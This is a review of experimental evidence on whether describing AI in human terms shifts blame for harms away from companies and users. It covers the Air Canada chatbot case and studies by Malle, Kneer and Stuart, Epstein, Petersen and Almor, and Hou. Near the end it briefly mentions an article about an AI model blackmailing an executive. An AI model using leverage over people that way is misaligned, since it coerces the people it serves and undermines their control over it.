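# Does describing AI in human terms shift blame away from people? The experimental evidence

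## The claim and how it is tested

Anthropomorphic framing means describing or presenting an AI system as if it had human traits. One form is agentive wording, which makes the system the doer in a sentence, as in "the AI recommended a cure". The alternative, tool wording, makes the system an instrument of people, as in "the company used the AI to recommend a cure". Another form of anthropomorphic framing is the human-like persona, where a company gives its product a name, a voice, an age, hobbies or similar details.

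Critics object to describing AI in human terms for several reasons, including that it leads people to trust AI systems too much. Another objection is that when an AI system causes harm and everyone says "the AI decided", the people behind the system receive too little blame. Those people may be the developers who build the system, the deployers who put it into service, or the users who operate it. The objection is partly moral, but it rests mainly on a prediction about how ordinary people assign blame, which psychologists can test by experiment.

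### The critics' case

Watson (2019), in *The Rhetoric and Reality of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence*, put the point in terms of authority. An algorithm has power over a criminal sentence only because some person chose to give it that power, and the choice absolves nobody. Anthropomorphic talk clouds this, and the temptation to cede authority to algorithms then threatens "our ability to hold powerful individuals and groups accountable". Watson also offered a guess at the psychology. A human expert with a good record is usually trustworthy and answerable for mistakes as well as accurate, so when a machine becomes as accurate as the expert, people credit it with the other two qualities too. (If that is right, a machine's performance may matter at least as much as the words people use for it.)

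By 2026 the argument had moved into policy advice. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argued that describing generative AI as if it were sentient draws attention away from developers. They called it a convenient tactic for companies that want legal and ethical distance from the harms their products cause. In May, a Brookings commentary on policy language, *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), argued that a phrase like "AI makes a decision" conflates the software's output with a person's choice to act on it.

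The proposed remedies change different things. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji would replace "the chatbot changed its mind" with "the chatbot produced inconsistent outputs", which removes the mental verb but still doesn't mention the company. Brookings wants the company named, so a law should identify the contractor that deploys a face-matching algorithm instead of stating that "AI verifies identity". An experiment that switches from agentive to tool wording can make both changes at once, so either could cause a difference in blame.

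Companies sometimes try to avoid responsibility for their software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the reply, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the same site ruled out claims after travel, and Moffatt could not get the refund. The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and was decided in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the submission remarkable, and held that the chatbot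 was just a part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

The case gives the critics less support than it seems to. The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's paraphrase. The airline gave no reasons for its position, and it denied liability for information from its human representatives as well as from the chatbot. Rivers also rejected the argument, but did so by applying the law of negligent misrepresentation, and someone reading a news story has no such rule to guide their judgment.

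*Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems* (Draisey, 2026) reports that Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and colleagues searched a database of more than 20 billion words of news for "AI" or "ChatGPT" paired with mental verbs such as "knows" and "learns", and found the pairing rarer than they had expected. Writers who did pair them were not always treating the system as a person.

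### Three steps

The critics' claim packs together three others:

1. Anthropomorphic framing raises perceived mind, that is, how far a person credits the AI with thoughts, intentions or feelings.
2. The more mind people perceive in an AI, the more they blame it for harm.
3. The more people blame the AI, the less they blame the humans behind it.

Only the third step is the blame shift that critics fear, in which blame on humans falls as blame on the AI rises. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. For example, *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied how such language changes people's perceptions of AI, which bears only on the first step. The third step doesn't follow from the second either, because people can blame the AI more without blaming humans less, just as someone who learns that a burglar had an accomplice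 won't necessarily think better of the burglar.

A study with a few hundred participants could also easily find no fall in the blame on the company even if the critics were right about all three steps. Suppose, for illustration, that the wording raises perceived mind by a respectable 0.4 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). Suppose also that each standard deviation of perceived mind adds 0.4 standard deviations of blame on the AI, and that each standard deviation of blame on the AI reduces blame on the company by 0.4. In a simple chain the effects multiply, so the wording would reduce blame on the company by 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064 standard deviations. An experimenter would need roughly 3,800 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small at the conventional 5 percent threshold.

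The wording might also shift blame without making readers see a mind in the AI. "The AI rejected the application" does not mention the bank, so a reader may not think to blame it, even while regarding the AI as ordinary software. In that case, the critics would be right that the wording shifts blame but wrong about why, and writers could fix the problem by naming the bank, whatever verb they used for the AI.

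A full test would therefore measure each link. Experimenters usually use vignettes, short written stories that participants read and judge. They write two versions that differ only in the framing, randomly assign each participant to one, and ask about the AI's mind and how much blame the AI and each human party deserve. Epstein and colleagues used vignettes in 2020 to compare wording that presents AI as an agent with wording that presents it as a tool. Many other experiments cover one or two links, so it matters which ones each experiment measures.

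### How people arrive at blame

An account of how people come to blame someone helps show where wording could affect that judgment. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) proposes one, called the path model. In this model, blame differs from judging that something bad happened, or that an act was wrong, because blame always targets an agent. It also needs grounds. People accept "it's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but not "he deserves blame, but I can't tell you why".

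The path begins when someone notices an event that violates a norm. The observer then considers whether an agent, either a person or a group, caused it. If no agent did, the observer may feel angry or sad but has nobody to blame. To be blamed, the agent must also be able to understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them, which is why people blame infants little or not at all.

If the observer thinks the agent acted intentionally, a good justification reduces blame and a selfish motive increases it. If the observer thinks the agent acted unintentionally, the observer still blames the agent if the agent had a duty to prevent the harm and the capacity to do so, which includes being able to foresee it.

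In agentive wording, the Air Canada episode becomes "the chatbot misled a grieving passenger". This gives the observer an agent when they are looking for one. If they also perceive a mind in the chatbot, they may accept it as the right kind of agent, perhaps even as one that acted intentionally, and stop looking. They have learned nothing about who wrote the refund rules or who tested the software, so they have no grounds to blame the airline.

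Yet the model gives equally good reasons to expect that the airline will still be blamed. An observer can work through the path's questions separately for each party. According to Malle and colleagues, even a modest causal contribution is enough to raise the later questions, so finding a second culprit does not end the assessment of the first. For a company, the questions about duty and capacity usually matter most. Calling the chatbot an adviser or giving it a name changes neither, because the airline still runs the website and could still have checked the answers. Rivers reasoned similarly that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The evidence on duty is thin, because most studies of moral judgment hold it constant, but it supports the same prediction. In research that Malle and colleagues review, people higher up a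 hierarchy had stronger obligations to prevent bad outcomes and got more blame when those outcomes occurred.

The critics' concern here is capacity, meaning the company's ability to foresee the harm. Wording that makes an AI sound independent may also make its conduct sound hard to foresee, and a company that could not have foreseen the harm has an excuse. Whether people accept that excuse has to be tested, because they could just as well conclude that anyone who releases an unpredictable machine had a stronger duty to watch it.

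Philosophers have argued for two decades over a version of that excuse called the responsibility gap, a term from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias wrote that responsibility follows control, so the operator normally answers for a machine that works as specified and the manufacturer answers for one that does not. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, an adaptive elevator leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that nobody could have predicted this, because the elevator had altered its own settings in response to traffic in the building. The gap consists of the cases in which no person has enough control over a machine's behaviour to be justly held responsible for it. This is a thesis about who deserves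 blame. Experiments can only show whether people go on blaming the manufacturer, which they may do whether or not Matthias is right.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a different danger, in which the nearest operator is blamed for what a system did despite having only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because here the operator absorbs the blame and the technology is protected. Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Press coverage in the following weeks centred on operator error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level in a crucial tank, so the operators were working from misleading information, and the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filter that clogged that morning.

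Elish and the critics of anthropomorphic wording agree that the organisation may escape blame, but the critics expect the machine to be blamed instead, whereas in Elish's cases a low-ranking human is. An experiment that measures only how much blame "humans" receive cannot distinguish these outcomes, because blame that moves from a company to its employee leaves the human total unchanged.

### Ratings, shares and rankings

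Even when the questionnaire lists the right parties, the result can depend on how participants are asked to assign blame. With separate ratings, they score each party on its own scale, such as 0 to 100, so one score can rise without another falling. With shares, they divide a fixed total among the parties, so more blame for one means less for another. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), for example, had mock jurors divide fault in percentages that added up to 100. With rankings, participants only put the parties in order.

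An invented example shows how far the three can diverge. Under tool wording, people rate a company's blame at 80, the user's at 20 and the AI's at 0. Under agentive wording, the AI's rating rises to 60 and the other two ratings stay the same.

| | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, tool wording | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Rating, agentive wording | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Share, tool wording | 80% | 20% | 0% |
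| Share, agentive wording | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Rank, tool wording | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank, agentive wording | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The company's share drops by 30 percentage points although nobody judges the company more leniently. The user likewise falls from second place to third without being judged more leniently. A ranking can also stay the same when blame does shift. If the company's rating had dropped from 80 to 65, it would still have ranked first.

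Shares of blame are useful to measure when a court divides a fixed sum of damages according to fault, because a company with a smaller share pays less, whatever people think of it. But an AI system cannot pay, so the amount the company owes also depends on whether it must cover the AI's share. Separate ratings for each party are a better measure of whether people judge the company less harshly.

*Responsibility judgments of wins and losses in the 2013 chess championship* recounts a 2011 finding by Teigen and Brun that when people judge just two parties, their responsibility ratings tend to add up to 100 percent. With more than two parties, the ratings no longer do so unless the experimenter tells people to divide a fixed number of points. Those studies concerned partners and team members, and people may judge machines differently. Still, if an experiment asks only about an AI and a single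 human, people could rate one lower when they rate the other higher, and this trade-off would disappear if the questionnaire also listed the developer.

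## What makes people blame a machine

The second of the critics' three steps is that people blame an AI more when they see more of a mind in it. This assumes that people will blame a machine at all, which many philosophers have thought absurd. Psychologists have been asking ordinary people since the mid-2010s, and most are willing to blame a machine.

The experiments mostly compare different agents: a robot with a human, a robot that looks like a person with one that looks like a machine, or a capable system with a simple one. None varies only the wording used to describe a system, so none can isolate the effect of wording that presents a machine as an agent. They can show which machines people blame and why. Most were also done before chatbots were widely used. Participants usually read about repair robots or farm robots unlike any they had encountered, and had to imagine them.

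### The robot in the mine

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) made the first comparison of moral judgments about humans and robots in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, using two online experiments with 316 participants. They adapted the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about killing one person to save several. In their version, a repairman or an advanced repair robot is checking the rails in a coal mine and notices four miners in a train that has lost its brakes. If the train stays on course, it will hit a wall and the four will die. If the repairman or robot switches it to a side rail, the four will live, but the train will kill a single miner working there.

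Participants blamed the human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing. They expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so.

About 30 percent of participants in these early studies did not accept that a robot can deserve blame. The researchers identified them from their written explanations. Some wrote that a robot has no moral compass or conscious thought, others that it only follows its programs, so the people who wrote the programs are to blame. Many of these participants set the blame slider to zero. A robot's average score therefore combines ratings from a majority who blame it on much the same grounds as a person and a minority who refuse to blame it at all. If the average rises, the majority may have become harsher or the minority may have shrunk. A smaller minority would matter more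 to the critics, because some of those who refuse to blame the robot blame the programmers instead.

Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found the same pattern of blame in Japan and the United States, although fewer Japanese participants refused to blame the robot. They suggest that the robot gets extra blame because people can easily put themselves in the repairman's place and understand why he could not bring himself to kill someone, but find this harder to do with a robot. If that is right, people blame the robot more for doing nothing because they see too little of a human mind in it. This is the opposite of what the critics' second step predicts, at least when the humanlike response is an excuse.

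### Does a human look matter?

The 2015 experiments described the robot only in words. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) added drawings. In its first experiment, 633 people read the mine story beside a picture of a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical robot or a stationary AI with no robot body. The text for the two robots was identical.

When the story used neutral language, participants gave the human 47.9 points of blame for diverting the train and 27.8 for doing nothing. The mechanical robot got 24.0 points for diverting it and 31.4 for doing nothing. Like the human, the humanoid robot got more blame for diverting the train than for doing nothing, by about 10 points. A drawing alone seemed able to make people judge a robot as they would a person.

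The evidence for this is weak. When the researchers compared the two robots directly, the p-value was .11. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drawing had no effect, and researchers conventionally want it below .05. A second experiment, with 941 participants, failed to reproduce the pattern, and people blamed the mechanical robot, too, more for acting than for standing by. In a third, with 423, the contrast between the human and the mechanical robot reappeared, but only as a trend (p = .08). The result for the stationary AI also doesn't fit well with the idea that people judge a machine like a human because it looks human, since participants judged this AI in the human pattern as well. Malle and Scheutz suspect that people had no mental picture of "an AI" and fell back on their general sense of right and wrong.

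In the first experiment, a change in the wording about the victim, rather than the machine, did affect the results. When participants read about directing the train "toward the single miner", the difference between the human and the mechanical robot disappeared.

In a University of Helsinki experiment on a similar dilemma, however, participants thought a decision less ethically sound when a humanoid robot made it than when a human or a traditional-looking robot did, according to *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality of Their Decisions*, from Neuroscience News. So if a robot looks human, people may treat it more like a human, or more harshly than they would a human or a traditional-looking robot, and nobody can yet predict which.

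### A robot that knew the risk

Trolley problems are unusual because the agent has a good reason for either choice. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) uses a more ordinary kind of wrongdoing. In its scenario, a farming company called Shill & Co. puts Jarvis in charge of its potato fields. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser to increase the yield, and the fertiliser pollutes the groundwater.

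The story varied in three ways. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting firm called Jarvis Ltd., or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not. The season was either dry, so that many people nearby suffered serious health consequences, or so rainy that the fertiliser washed out and harmed nobody. Each of 513 participants read one of the twelve versions (a 3 × 2 × 2 design) and rated on seven-point scales how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it.

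Participants judged the action equally wrong whatever type of agent Jarvis was (p = .758). Blame depended slightly on the type of agent, but whether Jarvis knew beforehand affected it far more, as expected under the path model of blame. Partial eta squared was .038 for the type of agent and .219 for Jarvis's knowledge. This statistic is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor explains, leaving aside what the other factors explain.

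Stuart and Kneer then tested whether people meant it literally when they said a robot knew something. Participants rated four statements: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in scare quotes), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. Someone who thinks of robot knowledge as a figure of speech should prefer the scare quotes or the "information" version. Participants showed no more preference for those versions when judging the robot than when judging the human or the firm, and Stuart and Kneer concluded that they were ascribing real knowledge to the robot.

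The data don't fully support that conclusion. Participants rated each statement separately, so they could agree with all four without choosing between a literal and a loose sense. More importantly, the story had already told them that Jarvis "knows this", so someone who agreed that the robot knew may only have been repeating the story. The story also gave the robot a person's name and said it made "its own decisions". Every robot version used this anthropomorphic framing, and there was no plain version for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much of the mind participants perceived in the robot came from the framing.

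The strangest result was that when Jarvis, the robot, did not know about the pollution, participants blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. People usually blame a human more when a risky act turns out badly than when the person gets lucky, and in the same case participants did blame the employee and the firm more if people fell ill.

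They suggest that after real harm people want to find a human who will answer for it, so they play down the robot's guilt to keep looking for one. When nothing bad has happened, there is nobody to find and no reason to play down the robot's guilt. If this is right, it is good news for anyone worried about blame shifting away from people, since the robot would get the least blame when holding people to account matters most. But the explanation is a guess, because the experiment did not measure how much participants blamed any human behind the robot. The story included Shill & Co., but participants were not asked about it.

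The evidence for this effect is also shaky. The drop in blame for the robot was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not significant when it didn't (p = .078). In another experiment by the same two researchers, with nearly the same story, the outcome did not significantly affect how much participants blamed the robot.

### A cleverer robot and its owner

That sister experiment is the more useful of the two because it also included questions about the company. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart suspected that people attributed guilty minds to robots because earlier stories, including their own, had described the robots as close to human agents. So they made Jarvis a robot in every version of the story and varied its abilities.

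The simplest version of the robot, Jarvis, had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but none of pollution or human health. The middle version also had concepts of pollution and human health, could converse, and could form and test hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced version also had something like emotions. It learned "distress", for instance, by associating it with a low battery or an overheated motor. In every version, Jarvis was aware of a 20 percent chance that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater, and used it anyway. Half the stories ended in harm. The 347 participants separately rated the robot and Shill & Co., which owned and used it.

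Participants were much less inclined to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people at risk, and they blamed it much less than the other two. The middle and advanced robots got about the same blame, so the quasi-emotions made little difference. This is decent evidence for the second step, though blame seems to jump once a machine can understand what harm is, rather than rise steadily with every humanlike trait. The result fits with other work that Stuart and Kneer review. For example, Van der Woerdt and Haselager found that people blamed a robot more, and saw it as having more agency, when it seemed to fail through lack of effort than through lack of ability.

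By contrast, participants thought that the company, Shill & Co., had acted less wrongly and had known less about the risk when it used one of the more capable robots. They also blamed it less, but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = .055) and the effect was small (partial eta squared of .017, against .131 for the robot's blame). Kneer and Stuart nonetheless conclude that blaming an AI lowers the blame on its user, and in *Guilty Artificial Minds* they cite the result as something that research "has shown".

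Even if the drop in the company's blame is real, the blame may not have shifted to the robot. Participants rated how much blame the company deserved "for having Jarvis manage the fields". Handing fields to a robot that understands pollution and human health is less careless than handing them to one with no concept of pollution. Participants could have blamed the company less for this reason alone, regardless of how much they blamed the robot. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to change how much mind people see in the robot without changing its fitness for the job, for example by changing only the wording.

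### A warning system and a talking car

Jarvis ran the fields without supervision, but Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked whether people would also hold an AI responsible when it only advises. In their story, a driver reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches from the right with priority. The driver's AI assistant is either switched off or helping, and the story ends in either a crash or a narrow escape. The 746 participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100.

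When the cars crashed, an active assistant lowered the driver's rating by 28 points on average and raised the assistant's by 47, but the driver's was still 68 points higher. When the driver avoided the crash, the driver's rating fell by 43 points and the assistant's rose by 137, leaving the two roughly equal. The assistant got far more credit for a good outcome than blame for a bad one. Ratings of blame and praise followed the same pattern, so blame itself shifted from the driver to the assistant.

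Yet the same participants consistently described the assistant as a tool, so they apparently did not need to think of it as an agent to hold it partly responsible. This is a problem for both the critics' explanation of blame and their remedy, because readers who already accept that an AI is a tool may still blame it.

Longin and colleagues ran a control experiment with 194 people, in which a device without AI gave the warning before a crash. Participants held the device no more responsible when it was active than when it was not, and the researchers conclude that responsibility is shared only when AI is involved. Of all these comparisons, this is the closest to a test of wording, because little but the label changed, although the label does tell readers that this is a different kind of machine. The driver's responsibility rating still fell by 17 points when the ordinary device was active,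 though the drop was not significant in the study's main statistical model. Part of the 28-point fall in the AI version may therefore be leniency towards a driver who had help of any kind.

The questionnaire also listed only the driver and the device, not the car's manufacturer, so part of the shift may reflect the trade-off that Teigen and Brun found when people judged only two parties.

In half of the AI stories the assistant spoke to the driver, and in the other half it vibrated the steering wheel. The voice, a human-like feature, made no difference to how much responsibility participants assigned to anyone (p = .952). But participants only read about the voice, and hearing one might have a different effect.

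In an older experiment, *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, and others used a car that could steer and control its own speed. A third group used the same self-driving car, but with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice. Participants saw more mind in Iris than in the nameless self-driving car, rating them 7.30 and 5.86 on a ten-point scale that covered, among other things, how smart the car was and how well it could anticipate what was about to happen. Then another vehicle pulled out and hit them, in a crash the researchers had designed to be virtually unavoidable.

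Participants blamed Iris less than the nameless car (p = .03). The persona raised perceived mind but lowered blame, the opposite of the critics' second step. This is probably because the other driver was plainly at fault. Participants trusted Iris more, and people give a driver they think competent the benefit of the doubt when someone else causes the crash. Waytz and colleagues say their experiment could not show what happens when the car is at fault.

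Their blame score is also hard to use for the third step. It averages six answers about the responsibility of the car, its designers and the company behind it, and about whether each deserved punishment. The average doesn't show whether the persona may have reduced blame for the car, its makers or all of them. If it reduced blame for the makers, the company benefited from giving its product a human voice without any blame shifting to the car.

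## What changes when the same system is described as an agent instead of a tool

To test how a description affects blame, an experimenter has to keep the system the same and change only how it is described. Few researchers have done this and also asked how much blame falls on the people behind the system. The three main attempts produced conflicting results, largely because each changed something different along with the description.

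### A portrait and its makers

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate. The Paris art collective Obvious had made it with a generative adversarial network, a machine-learning system that can learn to imitate a set of pictures. Obvious apparently used lightly altered code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer, who received none of the money. The collective also selected, printed and marketed the image, but Christie's advertised it as the creation of an artificial intelligence and "not the product of a human mind".

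Epstein, Levine and colleagues based two experiments on this case in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020). Drawing on Watson, they predicted that a more humanlike AI would make all the humans involved seem less responsible.

In Study 1, 127 participants read about ELIZA, an AI that adds ghostly figures to news photographs. The story also involved an artist who worked with ELIZA, a technologist who created it, a curator who took one of the pictures to auction, and the crowd whose uploaded photographs were used to make the ghosts. In one version, the picture sold for $400,000. In the other, a court found that it violated copyright and imposed a $400,000 fine. Participants rated the responsibility of ELIZA and each human party on separate seven-point scales. They also rated how smart ELIZA was and how much it felt, anticipated and planned what was happening.

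Participants who saw more of a mind in ELIZA than the median participant did rated its responsibility at 4.75, compared with 3.03 among the rest. They also held the technologist and the crowd more responsible, but they did not hold the artist less responsible. The artist's share of the total fell only because the other parties' ratings rose. Study 1 did not vary the wording, so even the link between mind and responsibility may only reflect some participants' tendency to pick high numbers, which would lead them to rate the AI as smarter and nearly everyone as more responsible.

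Study 2 varied the description, with 320 new participants. In the tool story, software called ImageBrush "executes simple commands", while Alice, the artist, "plans and envisions the artwork". In the agent story, a neural network called SARA "creatively plans and envisions new artworks", while Alice helps only a little. In both stories, a technologist called Timmy creates the software.

Participants saw more mind in SARA than in ImageBrush (t = 2.75) and held it more responsible (t = 2.59). They held the artist less responsible (t = −3.38) and the technologist more responsible (t = 3.16). A t-value is the difference between two group averages divided by its standard error, which measures how much such a difference varies by chance. In samples of this size, values beyond about 2 in either direction are conventionally significant. The published p-value for the AI's responsibility, .0004, does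 not match a t of 2.59, which corresponds to about .01, or .005 for a one-sided test. It may be a mistake, since the same figure appears beside the artist's result. The difference in the AI's responsibility remains significant in a regression that also accounts for the outcome of the story (p = .007).

Participants also divided the $400,000 award or fine among the four human parties. Whether the story ended in a sale or a fine, the artist again got a smaller share under the agent description and the technologist a larger one. This confirms that responsibility shifted from the person who used the software to the person who built it. If describing AI as an agent let developers escape blame, as some critics worry, the technologist should have lost responsibility too. Because participants couldn't assign a share to the AI, these results can't show whether the agent description reduced the humans'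 combined responsibility.

The wording probably didn't cause all of this, though. In the ImageBrush story, Alice collects the photographs and makes the ghost, while in the other story SARA does both. Readers may have held Alice less responsible for SARA's picture because they understood that she did less of the work and Timmy's software did more. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of anthropomorphic language from that of agent-like behaviour.

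The sizes of the effects also suggest that behaviour mattered. The t-values imply that the agent story raised perceived mind by about 0.3 standard deviations and lowered the artist's responsibility by nearly 0.4. If the story had affected the artist's responsibility only by making the software seem to have a mind, the second effect would normally be smaller than the first, because indirect effects weaken at each step. This is only a hint, since four rough questions about ELIZA or SARA may understate how much perceived mind changed. The two groups may also no longer have been comparable, because 276 of the 596 people who started Study 2 dropped out or were left out of the final sample, many because they failed attention checks that included questions about the story.

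### Dr. A.I. and the company that made it

A better test would describe the same events with different grammar, which can change how much people blame a human. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) cites an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky in which Mrs. Smith reaches for a napkin and a tablecloth catches fire. Readers blamed her more, and held her liable for more money, when they read that "she toppled the candle" than when they read that "the candle toppled". Another team later replicated the result.

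Petersen and Almor wrote a similar pair of stories, in which a company called Health A.I. releases a language model, Dr. A.I., that recommends a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people go to hospital and one dies. In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice based on "what it knew" about users, and "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the tool version, Dr. A.I. "was designed to provide" good advice based on "the company's data", and the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The 122 participants, mostly first- and second-year undergraduates, separately rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100. They also rated their own experience with AI.

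Petersen and Almor conclude that agentive wording led people with little AI experience to hold the AI more responsible, and led everyone to hold the company less responsible. This would be the blame shift that critics fear, at least among the less experienced. But the average ratings show no sign of it:

| Average responsibility rating | Agentive wording | Tool wording |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
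| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The company's average rating was slightly higher under agentive wording. But the ratings varied widely, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 points lower to 11 points higher. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

Petersen and Almor put little weight on these averages because the answers bunched around values such as 0, 50 and 100. They relied instead on a regression that uses only the order of the ratings. Bunching is a good reason to choose such a model, but it doesn't explain why the regression and the averages give different results, since the company's median ratings were also almost the same (72 and 71). The discrepancy probably comes from what "main effect" means in the regression.

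The model lets the effect of wording depend on a participant's experience with AI. In simplified form:

effect of agentive wording on the company's rating = a + c × L

Here L is the logarithm of the participant's experience with AI, a is the "main effect" of the wording, and c is the interaction between wording and experience. The main effect is the effect on someone for whom L is zero, meaning someone with almost no experience of AI, rather than the average effect, unless the researchers first shift L so that its average is zero.

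Suppose a is −6 points and c is +3. Agentive wording lowers the company's rating by 6 points among people whose L is zero. For someone who rates their experience at 10 out of 100, L is about 2.3, and the wording raises the rating by about 1 point. At an experience of 50, it raises the rating by almost 6 points. The main effect is negative even though most people with any experience of AI judge the company more harshly when the wording is agentive.

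For the company, Petersen and Almor report a main effect of wording (z = −2.01) and an interaction between wording and experience (z = 2.42); a z-value is read much like a t-value. They take this to mean that agentive wording reduced the company's responsibility at every level of experience, and most among the more experienced. The signs don't fit that account, because if the wording had an effect in the same direction for everyone, and a stronger one as experience grew, the two numbers would have the same sign.

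Their model for the AI's responsibility also has a negative main effect and a positive interaction. They interpret this pattern in the AI model as agentive wording raising the AI's rating among inexperienced participants. If they coded the two wordings the same way in both models, inexperienced participants also held the company more responsible under agentive wording, and only the more experienced held it less responsible. That would fit the raw averages, because half the participants rated their experience at 10 or below. Under either coding, the results don't establish that agentive wording generally makes people hold a company less responsible.

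The stories differ in more than grammar. Only the agentive version calls the recommendation an error, and only the tool version explicitly makes the company the creator of Dr. A.I. and the owner of its data. Readers could hold the company more responsible in the tool version because of those facts. But both versions end with families preparing a lawsuit against Health A.I., which draws every reader's attention to the company and may hide an effect of the wording.

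In a later dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, Petersen (2025) found that agentive wording can raise the AI's perceived responsibility for both good and bad outcomes. Eye-tracking showed that this wording also made verbs that normally need a living subject easier to process when the subject was an AI. This suggests that the wording affects how people read about AI before they judge it. These results are evidence for the first two steps of the critics' claim, but not for the third.

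*Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* also tested reactions to bad medical advice. In its scenario, an adviser on a healthcare platform gives incorrect advice and a user loses money. Describing an AI adviser in human rather than mechanical terms had no significant effect on how participants assigned responsibility. Participants who credited the adviser with deeper human attributes did blame the platform less, as the critics would expect. But they also trusted the adviser more, so a generally favourable view of the technology could explain both.

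### Reading about AI before judging a harm

Hou and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 815 people in the United States who had no computer science background. Most of their questions were about general views of AI, such as whether it benefits society, but one set was about who was responsible for harm.

Participants answered the questions, read a packet of three articles, and then answered similar questions. Some packets were about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. The researchers wrote an anthropomorphic and a plain version of each, changing the verb, the AI's role in the sentence, or both. For example, "AI is crafting content" might become "AI is being used to produce content". A fifth packet, which warned about the dangers of AI, let the researchers check whether an hour or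 less of reading could change anyone's mind at all.

Participants then read short scenarios and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gives a wrong answer about allergies and a customer has a life-threatening reaction. All participants read the same scenarios, whichever packet they had received.

Hou and colleagues analysed the changes in ranking with Bayes factors. A p-value above .05 doesn't reveal whether an effect is absent or the sample was too small to detect it. A Bayes factor can help, because it compares how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses:

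BF₀₁ = probability of the data if there is no effect ÷ probability of the data if there is an effect

A value of 7 means that the data are seven times as probable if there is no effect as if there is one. By convention, values above 3 count as moderate evidence for no effect, and values between 1/3 and 3 are inconclusive. The researchers must decide in advance what effect sizes are plausible. For the rankings, Hou and colleagues used a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of a quarter of a place.

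With both technologies combined, the anthropomorphic packets apparently did not make people rank the AI as more responsible or the humans as less responsible. The Bayes factors in favour of no effect were 6.67 for the user, 6.36 for the developer or deployer, and 7.32 for the AI. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on the developer (4.91) but was inconclusive for the user (2.64) and the AI (2.82).

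These results are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. When the researchers halved the effect size they considered plausible and analyzed each technology separately, every responsibility result became inconclusive. A modest shift in blame can also leave rankings unchanged.

A bigger problem is that the warning packet didn't change the rankings of humans either. The packet included an article about an AI model blackmailing an executive, and it made people much more pessimistic about AI's effect on society (the Bayes factor in favour of a change was more than 147,000). But the evidence favoured no change in how much responsibility people assigned to users (Bayes factor 4.83) or developers (3.27), and was inconclusive for the AI. If such warnings don't affect how people judge a restaurant's faulty chatbot, changing a few verbs in an article about how chatbots work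 was unlikely to. People may judge such cases on the facts in front of them rather than on what they have just read about AI in general.

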